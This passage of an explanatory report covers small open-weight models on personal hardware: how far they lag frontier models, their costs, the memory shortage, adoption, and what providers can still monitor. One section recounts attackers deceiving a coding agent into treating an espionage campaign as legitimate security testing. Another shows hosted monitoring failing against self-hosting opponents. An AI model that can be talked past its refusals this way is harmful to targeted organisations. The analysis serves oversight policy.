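| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
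| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

The four results are not independent, because the index included both sets of questions at the time. Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The long lag on LM Arena, which has no answer key to train on, fits that warning, although small models were catching up fastest there.

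Two of the study's assumptions favour small models. It used existing scores, mostly from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and did not test 4-bit copies on the cards. It also allowed for only about 8,000 tokens of text. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and Somala and Emberson estimate that the cache would then take 15 GiB. If the rest of their calculation stayed the same, the limit would fall to about 25 billion parameters on the newer card and 11 billion on the older one, although there are ways to shrink the cache.

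As of late 2026, Epoch's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, has no newer version of the study. The closest thing to an update is Artificial Analysis's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the firm's index. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, a lag within Epoch's range. But GPT-5 also had a higher setting, so the lag behind the best model was probably longer.

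### The gap for open-weight models of any size

Headlines about open models being a few months behind the strongest models usually refer to open models that are too large for any laptop. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need the memory of eighteen RTX 5090 cards even with its weights stored at four bits each. In *Are local LLMs worth it?* (2026), Thomas Hegghammer, an academic who has spent two years running models at home, puts the cost of a private machine for the largest open models at £30,000 to £40,000.

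In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measured this gap on 3 December using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The index estimates model ability and test difficulty together, so that models from different years share one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November. The count rises by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it depends partly on the measurement date.

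Other general measures give similar results. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months for long tasks.

The gap is wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to public tests, or the private tests may cover skills that open models lack.

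Cybersecurity scores matter more for oversight than general scores do. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

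### The gap for personal hardware

A model that fits on a gaming card can at best equal the strongest open-weight model, so it trails the strongest models overall by at least as much as that model does. On the Progress Index, the gap is clearly larger. The table combines Raschka's scores with those in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a comparison of small models from the same week.

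| Model | Where it can run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed; hosted only | 368 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Data-centre hardware | 337 |
| Amazon Ergo | Data-centre hardware | 323 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | Gaming card or good laptop | 300 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Ordinary laptop | 256 |

Claude Fable 5, a closed model, reached Ergo's level 177 days before Raschka's count. Qwen4, the best model for a gaming card, scores lower than Ergo, so it must be at least 177 days, or about six months, behind the closed models.

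The lag is much longer for a 7-billion-parameter model. K2 Horizon 7B scores about the same as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which scores 253. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 set to low reasoning. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so K2 Horizon 7B is at least sixteen months behind. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two indices.

In July 2026 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said the gap for personal hardware was years. He and Epoch, which estimated 6 to 12 months, can both be right, because the gap depends on the machine, the task and how long the user is willing to wait. Epoch assumed one of the best gaming graphics cards on sale, which costs a little under $2,500. Most people have a phone or an ordinary laptop, which needs a model of roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer.

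Speed also matters, because small models make up for some of their weakness by reasoning at length, which takes much longer on a personal machine than in a data centre. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page, the model wrote 160 million tokens during the firm's tests, against a median of 43 million for similar models. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle at the default reasoning setting, it took 21 minutes and used about 25,500 tokens, nearly nine-tenths of them for reasoning. That is about 20 tokens a second, on hardware better than most people own.

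A user can turn the reasoning down, but the model then performs worse. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed Qwen3.8 27B in November 2026 with a Progress Index score of 303 at its highest setting, 283 at the low setting and 262 with no reasoning. Published scores are usually for the highest setting, so someone who turns reasoning down to get an answer in seconds gets considerably worse performance than those scores indicate.

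The gap could be even wider on some tasks. Hegghammer judges that Qwen3.8 27B is stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, and that it can do perhaps 70% of the work Hegghammer gives to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Knowing how many months the model lags on a benchmark doesn't help much in judging how far behind it is on the other 30%.

### Where small models match large ones

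On many tests, small models do as well as models dozens of times their size. In August 2026 Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), one point behind the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. By December the index used different tests and the same model scored 20, so the August and December scores are not comparable. On the December version, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 and GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, scored 28.

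Small models have also become good at short tasks with tools. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at the medium setting. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of a set of hard command-line problems, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at the low setting. 智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, on six tests, including software engineering and office automation.

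### Where they fall short

Factual recall is harder to fit into a small model. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it must have stored a minor poet's birthplace in its parameters to recall it. Artificial Analysis tests recall with AA-Omniscience, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for made-up ones. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. GPT-5 scored −10 at both the low and medium settings, and a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family as Qwen3.5 27B scored −30. Artificial Analysis concluded that models below 32 billion parameters could not close this gap by reasoning for longer.

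The scores have since risen sharply. In *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026), Artificial Analysis gives −6 for Qwen3.8 27B and −2 for MiniCPM5, which has 15 billion parameters. These models may not contain many more facts, however, because the test penalises wrong answers, and a model can also raise its score by declining more often to answer questions it would get wrong. That makes it safer to rely on, but the user still doesn't get the missing fact. A local model with a search tool can look up much of what it has not stored.

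Long tasks are also a problem, because a difference in accuracy that hardly shows on a test of single questions becomes large over many steps. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13%. The effect is usually milder in practice because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a model that gets stuck in loops is bad at this.

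Users' accounts are consistent with this. Ellis finds a local model useful but does not trust it to work unsupervised. Hegghammer found that the gap between home and data-centre models grew in late 2025, when tool use became important and many weak models proved almost useless as agents. Hegghammer now gives the home model simple, repetitive jobs, such as finding broken links in 3,000 files of notes, and sends nearly everything else to larger open models in a data centre. It is often hard to tell in advance whether the small model can handle a task.

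These reports come from two experienced users, neither of whom had tried Qwen4. Small agents do better on benchmarks than the reports suggest. Tuning to benchmarks could explain some of the difference, and so could quantisation, since published scores often come from copies running in a data centre rather than the quantised ones people run on their own hardware.

### When a capability becomes local

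Small models can keep gaining abilities without catching up with the largest ones. By April 2026, a good laptop could run a model that matched GPT-5's medium-setting performance on one index. But the best closed models then scored 57 on that index, against 42 for the best small model. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because a given task becomes cheap and open while closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible.

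A steady lag can also mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla used data on the longest tasks that models can complete in half of attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the models behind them can. If models on personal hardware followed the same trend a year behind, the ratio would be about 4.5, and at two years about 20.

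That ratio may be all a business needs to choose a model, but for oversight, the date when a particular harmful ability becomes available on personal hardware is often more important. In an October 2026 report by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. GLM-5.3 is far too large to run on a gaming card. Once a model that fits on one can do the same, its users can write such attacks without any company being able to see their requests, however far ahead the best closed models are by then. The delay gives defenders some time, which Firefox's developers could use to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. That would make this ability less useful to an attacker.

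## Prices, and when running a model locally makes economic sense

Models that fit on personal hardware can now do useful work, but saving money may not be a reason to run them there, because a data centre gets far more output from a chip than a single user can.

### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. For each of six benchmarks, it took scores that well-known models had reached, tracked the price per token of later models that did at least as well, and fitted a trend. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the scores, the yearly price drop ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900.

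The price fell unevenly. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat its score for $0.13 in May 2024, and Phi 4 did so for $0.12 that December, so nearly all of the fall came in the first fourteen months. The factor of 900 seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions. That yearly rate is extrapolated from four models released within seven months. Epoch warns that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

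A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. A reasoning model can charge less per token and still cost more per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they took from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's pages. Then they fitted

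log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. The main results use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest.

| Test | Yearly price fall, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
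|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | no estimate | no estimate |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software result is so uncertain that its interval includes a price rise.

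The last two columns show how Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. If that price falls, better technology is the likely reason, because hosts have little profit to give up. They then allow for hardware costs falling by 30% a year and attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, which can include methods that let a smaller model reach the same score.

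The factor of 3 describes the best offers on the market. Across all the open-weight models in the data, prices on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an uncertainty interval that includes no change. The paper suggests that many developers are aiming at other things, such as speed.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch's: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data starts in April 2024, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The start date probably matters a lot, because the price of matching GPT-4's science score had almost stopped falling by May 2024. Counting tokens may matter less, since *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* also measures cost per task and its headline rate is equivalent to a factor of 64 a year, though its example starts with GPT-4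 in June 2023.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Users' bills may not fall at all, though. The cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose over the same period because the new models were larger and reasoned for longer.

People who run models at home benefit from better algorithms by downloading a newer model, but competition between hosts helps only the hosts' customers.

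### What hosts charge

The prices below come from two studies. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) lists January 2026 prices for closed models. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives August 2025 prices for open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

| Model | Type | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
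|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Leading closed model | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | Mid-priced closed model | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | Cheap closed model | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | Large open-weight model | $0.22 | $0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Small open-weight model | $0.035 | $0.138 |

Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the table is a better guide to the spread of prices than to prices in December 2026. Output from Opus 4.5 cost about 180 times as much as output from Qwen3-8B. Anyone with a good laptop could run Qwen3-8B locally, but this would save little because its output cost only 14 cents per million tokens.

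### Memory bandwidth

On personal hardware, reading the parameters from memory for each token usually takes longer than the arithmetic. So the maximum speed, in tokens per second, is the memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read per second) divided by the size of the model.

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 4 GB. A phone has to read the whole model to write each token, so one that reads 60 GB a second can write at most 15 tokens a second.

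| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Maximum speed for one user |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 15 tokens/s |
| Apple M4 Max (high-end laptop or desktop) | 546 GB/s | 137 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 1,800 GB/s | 450 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 (data-centre chip) | 4,800 GB/s | 1,200 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also has to read its cache of the text so far, but the ratios between devices hold up fairly well. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the average query took 37 seconds on the iPhone and 3.5 seconds on the M4 Max. The M4 Max was 10.5 times as fast, and it has 9.1 times the bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models of the same total size have a higher speed limit.

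### Batching

A server has the same limit for each user, but it can serve many users with one reading of the parameters. This is called batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for each step, in which every request in the batch gets one new token, as the larger of two quantities:

p × N ÷ B and 2 × N × b ÷ C

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the chip's FLOP per second. The first quantity is the time to read the parameters, which is the same for one request or a hundred. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with each request. The two are equal when

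b = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

Up to that point, serving extra users takes almost no extra time. Erdil's formula applies to short texts on a single chip, where the cache is small enough to ignore.

An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. When it runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, reading the 16 GB of parameters takes 3.3 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes less time than that unless the batch has at least about 208 requests. At $2 an hour, the rate Erdil assumes for the slightly older H100, a million tokens cost $1.85 with one user and less than one cent with 208 users, each of whom still gets about 300 tokens a second.

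No real service is that efficient, since demand varies and each user's cache takes up memory and takes time to read. But batching still saves a lot of energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran three models on an Nvidia B200 and found that processing 64 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per query by a factor of 11 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 6,449 joules to 548.

A person running a model on their own laptop has no other users' requests to batch with their own. The exception is repeated sampling, where a user who wants eight attempts at the same question can run them as a batch of eight. Phones may not have enough memory for batching. According to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who builds models for phones, developers sometimes split up work that would normally run in parallel.

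### A laptop, a graphics card and a hosted service

These figures allow a rough comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model. It assumes the user already owns the laptop, so the only laptop cost counted is electricity, at the American business rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured 240 watts on a desktop with the M4 Max chip, and the range below assumes the model runs at 50% to 100% of its maximum speed. The graphics card costs $2,000, spread over two years. Hosted prices are averages of the input and output prices above.

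| Cost per million tokens | 100,000 tokens a day | 30 million a day | 300 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop the user already owns | $0.06 to $0.12 | too slow | too slow |
| New RTX 5090 | about $27 | about $0.09 | about $0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B from a host | $0.09 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.23 | $0.23 | $0.23 |

In the first row, the electricity for the laptop costs about as much as having a company run a similar model, as anyone who understands batching would expect. At German electricity prices, which Knoop and Holtmann put at about $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the laptop would cost 20 to 39 cents. A person who uses 100,000 tokens a day would pay about $3 a year for a hosted model, so cost isn't a good reason for them to choose either option.

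A new graphics card makes sense only if it is busy. Knoop and Holtmann calculate the break-even time as

hardware cost ÷ (tokens per day × (hosted price − own running cost))

Compared with paying for GPT-5 nano, an RTX 5090 pays for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day. At one million a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. The paper describes 30 million as typical of a small team, but that is about 350 tokens per second around the clock. Its abstract reports break-even in under four months, which is true for a $500 card or when the alternative is the more expensive GPT-5 mini, but not for an RTX 5090 compared with GPT-5 nano.

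A closer competitor than GPT-5 nano is the same open-weight Qwen3-8B run by a hosting company, which charges less than half of GPT-5 nano's price. Compared with that, the card takes about 780 days to break even. Compared with Opus 4.5, it pays for itself in four days, but only for work that an 8-billion-parameter model can do just as well.

When API prices fall, a card takes longer to break even. If the price of GPT-5 nano halved on the day someone bought the card, breaking even would take about 590 days instead of 292. The owner can download better models in the meantime, but has already paid for the card.

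Renting a data-centre chip has the same problem. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) prices an Nvidia A100 at $2,241 a month. To match hosted prices of $0.15 to $0.60 per million tokens, it would have to process 3.7 to 14.9 billion tokens a month. In the tests it processed the equivalent of 288 million a month, an average of only 110 tokens a second, at a cost of almost $8 per million. Knoop and Holtmann got up to 6,894 tokens a second from a much cheaper card by sending it many short requests at once, so how people use a chip can matter more than which chip they have.

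Many cost estimates ignore how busy the server will be. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public calculators and found that over 90% take only the model and the number of tokens as inputs. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) prices an eight-chip server at $1.013 million over five years. It warns that its cost per token assumes enough work to keep the server busy, and that hosted services may be cheaper for occasional use.

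Saad-Falcon and colleagues are more optimistic about local use. They simulated a day with 80 million queries, in which software sends the easier ones to small models on M4 Max machines and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. With 80% of the routing decisions correct, this cut costs by 59% compared with sending everything to the large model. But they attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models. A company could get that saving, and probably a larger one, by running the small models in its data centre too. On identical models, the B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max, even without batching.

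So low running costs do little to explain why anyone would run a small model at home. The economic case is good for a business that uses a small model steadily and heavily, and such a business is in effect running its own small data centre.

### Why people choose local models anyway

A developer cares less about the total cost of running a model than about who pays it. A free app with 10 million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day would cost its developer about $8 million a year at GPT-5 nano's price. Running the model on users' devices removes that bill, which can make it worthwhile for the developer even if it wastes electricity overall. It also removes the risk that a sudden rise in popularity produces a bill the developer can't pay.

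Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. Knoop and Holtmann wrote their guide for small and medium-sized businesses that hesitate to send sensitive data to a hosted service, because the data could leak and because of laws such as Europe's GDPR and America's HIPAA, which covers health data. These businesses may be choosing between a local model and no AI at all, in which case GPT-5 nano's price does not matter.

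Local models can also respond faster, because the request doesn't have to cross a network. This helps most with short tasks such as completing a sentence. For long documents, whether they are faster depends on the hardware. When Knoop and Holtmann sent eight requests of about 8,000 tokens each at once, the RTX 5090 began to answer in under half a second, but a $500 card took almost ten seconds. Phones are slower still, and Separate Concerns finds that people are even less willing to wait on a phone than elsewhere.

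Finally, a downloaded model works without an internet connection and stays available. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some old models had become more expensive, usually because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. A company that has built a product around one model might keep its own copy for that reason alone.

### The memory shortage

Local models need memory, and memory became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. AI data centres are the main cause. Their orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity for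 DRAM and flash storage, according to a forecast by the market research firm IDC described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026).

IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and PC shipments to fall to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. It expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027. It doesn't expect relief before the second half of 2028. In an earlier analysis, IDC (2025) suggested that the shift of chip production from consumer devices to AI servers might be permanent.

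heise online's *High RAM prices* predicted that manufacturers would raise prices or put less memory in their 2026 phones and laptops. Some have cut memory. Separate Concerns points out that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. The engineer finds that on a phone with 8 GB, an app that uses more than about 2 GB risks being shut down by the system. At 4 bits per parameter, 2 GB is enough for fewer than 4 billion parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter model in the examples above wouldn't fit.

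Download size is another obstacle, since users are reluctant to download a large file for one app. Phone makers can avoid this problem by installing a model in advance. Memory and download limits therefore favour vendor-managed models on phones, while user-run models are more practical on computers.

More expensive memory raises costs for data centres too, but hundreds of users share each gigabyte in a server, and it can be in use all day. A laptop may use the memory that holds a model for only a few minutes a day. The shortage therefore makes local models less attractive compared with hosted ones for people who would have to buy new hardware, but it doesn't affect machines that people already own. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that the memory of the best consumer hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. Even in December 2026, IDC noted that some holiday deals offered laptops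 with 16 GB for under $500. Such a laptop can hold a 4 GB model, although it probably can't run it very fast.

### How many people run models locally

Far fewer devices may have a model installed than could run one, and people may use the model on far fewer still.

Shipments give a rough upper limit on the number of new devices that could run a local model. IDC's forecast implies about 1.09 billion phones and 255 million PCs for 2026, but gives little information about their memory. IDC expects shipments of phones below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 285 million in 2026, which would mean about 70 million more shipments of phones above that price. Some of that rise reflects higher prices for the same hardware, so price is only a loose guide to memory. IDC (2026) also reports that makers of cheap Android phones are cutting their low-end models, so some buyers may get a better phone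 and others may keep an old one.

People can have a model installed without choosing it. Google's Chrome browser, for example, comes with support for a built-in model, so a count of installed copies would include many people who have never knowingly used one. Download counts can miss users, because someone can download a single file and copy it to a whole office.

There is less evidence on how much people actually use local models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that most queries go to the leading models in data centres, but don't say what share runs locally. The engineer at Separate Concerns calls mobile models a niche subject and knows few people or companies that work on them.

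Saad-Falcon and colleagues' best-known result is that local models could handle 88.7% of the single-turn chat and reasoning queries they tested. This measures what the models can do, not how much people use them. A query counted as handled if at least one of more than 20 models got it right, so the figure assumes that the user always picks the best model for the question. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, managed 71%, but it needs a computer with far more memory than most people have. A 4-billion-parameter model managed about 50%, and 38% when compressed to fit on an iPhone and tested on a smaller set of queries.

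These percentages show how much use could move to personal hardware, but they don't show that any has moved. Such a shift would be hard to notice because, while a host can count every token it sells, a model on a disconnected computer sends no usage data, and download figures don't show whether anyone ran the file.

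## What a provider can still monitor when the model runs elsewhere

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut people off. When the model runs on someone else's machine, the company keeps only some of these powers, depending mostly on who controls the software around the model.

### Monitoring a hosted model, step by step

Ansari compared the tools that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered their customers in May 2026. The tools form six steps when arranged in the order a company might use them to deal with a case of misuse.

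1. Account identity. Each request carries a key that belongs to a registered customer. Anthropic can ask for identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances. New customers also start with low limits: Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000. But the customer is often a business with its own app, and the provider may know little about the people who use that app.

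2. Logs. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 under special terms for certain powerful models. Some OpenAI customers have an agreement that the company will retain none of their data, which leaves investigators much less to search later.

3. Automatic classifiers. Small models or fixed rules check prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Google's customers can adjust the filters for hate speech and dangerous content, but not the one for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers call themselves, while Anthropic runs its checks on its own servers.

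4. Human investigation. Staff look into what the classifiers flag. They can connect requests that seem harmless one at a time, or accounts that seem unrelated.

5. Suspension. Anthropic's policy allows it to slow an account down, suspend it or close it for good.

6. Repair or withdrawal. The provider can improve its classifiers, change the model or retire it. Every customer gets the change, and nobody can keep using the old version.

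Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that involved most of these steps. In September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that the agent was doing 80 to 90% of the work. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It then improved its classifiers.

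The attackers convinced the model it was doing legitimate security testing, so its training to refuse such requests failed. Monitoring caught them anyway, though only after they had broken into a few of their targets. We can't tell from this case what share of such campaigns Anthropic catches, since a provider can report only the ones it notices. If the group had run a model on its own machines, no AI company would have had requests to examine. The targets could still have found traces of the break-ins on their own networks.

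### Who holds each power

The table takes the six steps through the four ways of running a model.

| Step | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model on another company's servers | Vendor-managed model on a device | User-run model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Developer | Host | Vendor may know the device or account, but need not know who wrote a prompt | No outside company |
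| Logs | Developer, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Host, with the same exception | Usually not the vendor; an app or website that calls the model can keep its own | User, or the owner of the machine |
| Automatic classifiers | Developer | Host, if it chooses to run them | Vendor can build them into the software without seeing the results | User, if they want them |
| Human investigation | Developer | Host, which may or may not tell the developer | Vendor, if users send reports | Police or an employer with access to the machine |
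| Suspension | Developer | Host, but the customer can go elsewhere | Vendor can disable a feature or block an app | Nobody, in practice |
| Repair or withdrawal | Developer, for everyone | Host; the developer can only offer a new version | Vendor, when the device next connects | User decides whether to update |

When other companies host an open-weight model, each host sees only its own customers' requests and may have less reason than the developer to investigate them. The developer of a closed model sees the requests on its own servers in one place, so it has a better chance of recognising someone who comes back.

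A vendor that can change or disable the model on people's devices can act when someone discovers a flaw that affects every user, such as giving dangerous medical advice. That ability doesn't help the vendor find one person who is using the model for fraud.

### How well the hosted tools work

Of Ansari's twenty mechanisms, six monitor use, seven verify records or claims, and seven restrict what people or models can do. Fifteen already have a commercial basis. Ansari expects two more to be ready within about three years, considers two to be research problems, and calls one speculative. One of the research problems is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which takes far too much computation to be practical for the largest models.

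A "commercial basis" means only that at least one major provider sells or runs the underlying technology. Ansari rates separately how well each mechanism would hold up against various opponents:

| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with the resources of an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal group | 3 |
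| State-level organisation that runs the model itself | 0 |

So the tools work best against the customers they were designed for, and they need the operator's cooperation. Someone who runs a model at home is both the user and the operator, so the score of 13 doesn't apply, even if that person has very little money or skill. Ansari writes that a model on an unsupervised consumer machine has no shared system through which anyone could monitor it. The suggested fallback is to govern the chips, which seems much harder for a graphics card or laptop in someone's home than for a data centre.

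The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreeing with Ansari on five and scoring the other two slightly more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.74 if near misses count as partial agreement and 0.53 if they don't. Seven items are too few to make either figure reliable. The evidence also comes largely from the providers' own documentation, which is good evidence that a feature exists but weaker evidence that it catches anyone.

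### Chrome's built-in model

Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's computer in Google's Chrome browser, is an example of a vendor-managed model. Google told 9to5Google (2026) that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024. Many people found out only in spring 2026, when they noticed a large file called weights.bin. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that the model takes up about 4 GB and that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to download it.

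Chrome uses the model for its own features, such as scam warnings and help with writing, and websites can use it too. A news site, for example, can offer summaries by adding a few lines of code that call Summarizer.create(). The model then runs on the visitor's computer, so the site doesn't pay for the tokens and the text doesn't have to go to Google. But the site's code receives the summary and can send it to the site's own servers. A visitor who hears that the model runs "on the device" might wrongly assume that nobody else can see the result.

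The security firm TrendAI criticizes this arrangement in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. It says that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB model on suitable computers without asking. It also says that any website with a secure connection can then run the model any number of times, and that the user is not asked for consent or shown that the model is running.

Google's material supports much of this. The size matches, and *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes downloads, updates and removal as automatic. According to the same document, Chrome checks the computer before downloading the model, and starts the download when something first calls one of the built-in AI functions, so the installation is less universal than TrendAI's summary suggests. This fits what Chipp.in found on a test computer, where the AI setting was on but the model file was missing.

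The claim about limits is harder to settle. Google's security team told The Hacker News (2025) that Chrome's scam detection runs the model sparingly and has quotas on its use of the graphics chip. Those quotas don't contradict TrendAI, because they apply to one of Google's own features and don't show that Chrome limits a website that calls the model hundreds of times.

Google can change the model on all these computers without asking anyone. When a user, Jeremy Ellis (2025), asked on a Google discussion forum how to tell which version was installed, Thomas Steiner of Google replied that users won't know when an update has happened. Chrome deliberately hides the version from websites' code, although developers can look it up on a special browser page. Automatic updates help with safety because fixes reach people who would never install them themselves. But they also make failures harder to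 study, because a website that records a bad answer can't record which model version produced it.

Users can also remove the model and stop further downloads with a setting Google has been rolling out since February 2026. Chrome deletes the file automatically when the computer runs short of space. Companies can remove the model from employees' computers through a central policy, but Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* notes that some of Chrome's AI features don't use the local model and may keep running.

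Google says that these features work without sending the user's data to the cloud, so its staff have no prompts to search or conversations to investigate. A browser could still send Google a count of how often a feature runs, without any of the text. Google already gets similar counts from another safeguard on people's devices. *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* (Siew, 2026) reports that Google's fraud protection for Android has blocked more than 3.3 million attempts to install suspicious apps, on more than 770,000 devices.

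### Apple's on-device models

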